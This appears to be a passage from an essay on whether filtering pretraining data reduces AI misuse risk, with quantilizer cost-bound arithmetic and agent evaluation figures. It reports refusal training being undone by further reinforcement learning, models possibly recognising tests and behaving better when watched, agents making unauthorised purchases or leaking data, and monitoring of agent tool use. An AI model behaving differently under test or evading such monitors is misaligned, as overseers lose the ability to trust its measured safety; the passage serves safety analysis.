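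Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, interviewed Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that worked on the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues. Biderman thinks that companies keep the details of pretraining secret because they want to hide them from competitors and worry about copyright claims. A company could avoid much of this problem by testing its filter on a pair of small models and publishing only the results, as Chen and colleagues did at Anthropic.

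### Is filtering worth what it removes?

Developers and outside researchers also disagree about whether to rely on filtering. An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse has publicly explained why the company decided against it for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do. Removing more would probably have meant cutting a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make the models much less useful to scientists. Models that do their own research can also look up information they weren't trained on. Anthropic prefers classifiers that check conversations as they happen, because it can update them when a new attack appears.

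The explanation included no figures, so it's hard to reconcile with the more encouraging results of Chen and colleagues. Researchers who favour filtering want to know how Anthropic filtered, whether it tested the models with quizzes or realistic tasks, and whether it replaced the deleted documents with harmless text on related subjects. In their experience, such replacement prevents most of the damage to a model's abilities in ordinary biology.

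Their stronger argument for filtering concerns models with downloadable weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's classifier, and further training can remove its refusals. Wallace and colleagues used another round of reinforcement learning to bring gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. Restoring knowledge that was filtered out of the pretraining data takes more work than removing refusals. The case for filtering is weaker for a model that stays on a company's own servers, because the company can keep its other safeguards in place.

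One proposal would protect most of the value to scientists. A developer would pretrain one model on filtered text and then make two versions. The general version would go straight to ordinary post-training and serve nearly everyone. The specialist version would train on the removed text before post-training, and only registered users, such as biologists, could use it.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights. Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners who defend critical software, while Fable 5 is generally available with extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Any difference in their behavior therefore comes from the safeguards and can't be evidence about filtering pretraining data.

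If the two versions were truly separate, a quantilizer's designer would need a cost bound for each. In an earlier example, removing 90 per cent of the harm that depended on the filtered subject lowered the base cost from 0.1 to 0.046. If training on the removed text brought the base cost back to 0.1, the specialist version would need a q of about 0.022 to match the general version's bound at a q of 0.01, so biologists would get an agent that knows more but optimises less hard.

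The trade-off is different for papers about controlling AI systems, which have few uses outside AI safety. Most users would lose little if developers removed these papers from the training data, and a model might then know less about how people monitor it. But safety researchers now use models in their work, and a model that had never read the papers would help them less. Developers could offer these researchers a specialist version, trained on the papers and limited to registered users.

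One of the researchers who worked on O'Brien and colleagues' filtering paper has since worried that it was too optimistic. The paper reported the attacks that defeat filtering but put more emphasis on what filtering achieves. Companies might therefore treat a filter as a complete solution and neglect the harder research into safeguards that survive those attacks.

The same researcher has also changed position on search tools. In 2025 the team argued that a search tool adds little to a model's risk, because a malicious person could do the searching. That was more plausible when models mostly answered questions. By late 2026, agents were giving people who already knew how to program a great deal of extra help by running experiments for them day and night. An agent can do a lot of work on a project even when all the facts are public.

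False confidence in a filter could also lead a designer to set a quantilizer's q too low. Suppose the base cost is 0.1 and q is 0.1, which gives a bound of 1. A designer who assumes that a filter has cut the base cost to 0.01 might lower q to 0.01, believing that the bound is still 1. If the filter only cut the base cost to 0.09, the bound is 9.

### Why a released model isn't a sample from the filtered base

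Filtering changes the pretrained distribution, γ′, but companies then train the model much further. OpenAI taught the gpt-oss models to reason at length, refuse certain requests, browse the web and run code. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro with reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. This further training produces a new distribution, π, over what the released model does. Users see the average harm under π, while C′ is the average harm under γ′. Ordinary post-training doesn't cap the density ratio between π and γ′, and even a KL penalty limits only the average log of that ratio.

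The released model can look much safer than its base. On one set of written questions about biological threats, gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues trained it to stop refusing and do better at biology, it scored above the human experts. The original zero was a result of refusal training, so it is not evidence that filtering had kept the model from learning the answers.

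Wallace and colleagues note that browsing substantially raises models' scores on tests of biological risk, so a released agent with a browser may be more dangerous than its filtered base model.

Someone with the weights of both models could in principle correct for the difference by sampling outputs from the released model, multiplying the cost of each output a by γ′(a)/π(a), and averaging the results to estimate C′. But if refusal training has made a harmful plan a million times rarer, the plan will almost never appear in the sample, and when it does, its cost will be multiplied by about a million. The estimate would therefore usually be far too low and occasionally far too high.

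### Using the released system as the base distribution

A designer can avoid this problem by treating the released system, with a fixed prompt and fixed tools, as γ. The system's measured harm rate is then the right base cost, and the designer doesn't need to know what the filter did.

OpenAI has published figures that show how this might work. It gave its models tasks in realistic workplace software, such as email and sales applications, and counted bad outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction that tells the model when to ask the user for approval. The last column of the table assumes that each bad outcome has a cost of 1.

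| Model | Confirmation policy | Bad outcomes | Cost bound at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 18.8% | 1.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | 8.0% | 0.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | no | 3.4% | 0.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | yes | 3.0% | 0.30 |

A bound above 1 guarantees nothing here, so only the first row is useless. The confirmation policy more than halved Sol's rate without changing its training data. The improvement from Sol to Astra can't be credited to filtering either, because OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

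These bounds apply only to tasks like the ones in the test. OpenAI made those tasks deliberately tricky, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower. But OpenAI also cautions that a model may recognise when it is being tested. If it behaves better in tests than in use, the estimate of C would be too small. Public reports have a similar bias, because OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use for misaligned behaviour and users see only the harm that gets past the monitor.

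Rare harms are the hardest to rule out by testing. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Even if 54,000 tasks had produced no flags, a designer could be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate of serious misbehaviour was below about one in 18,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise a rate of one in 18,000 to one in 180.
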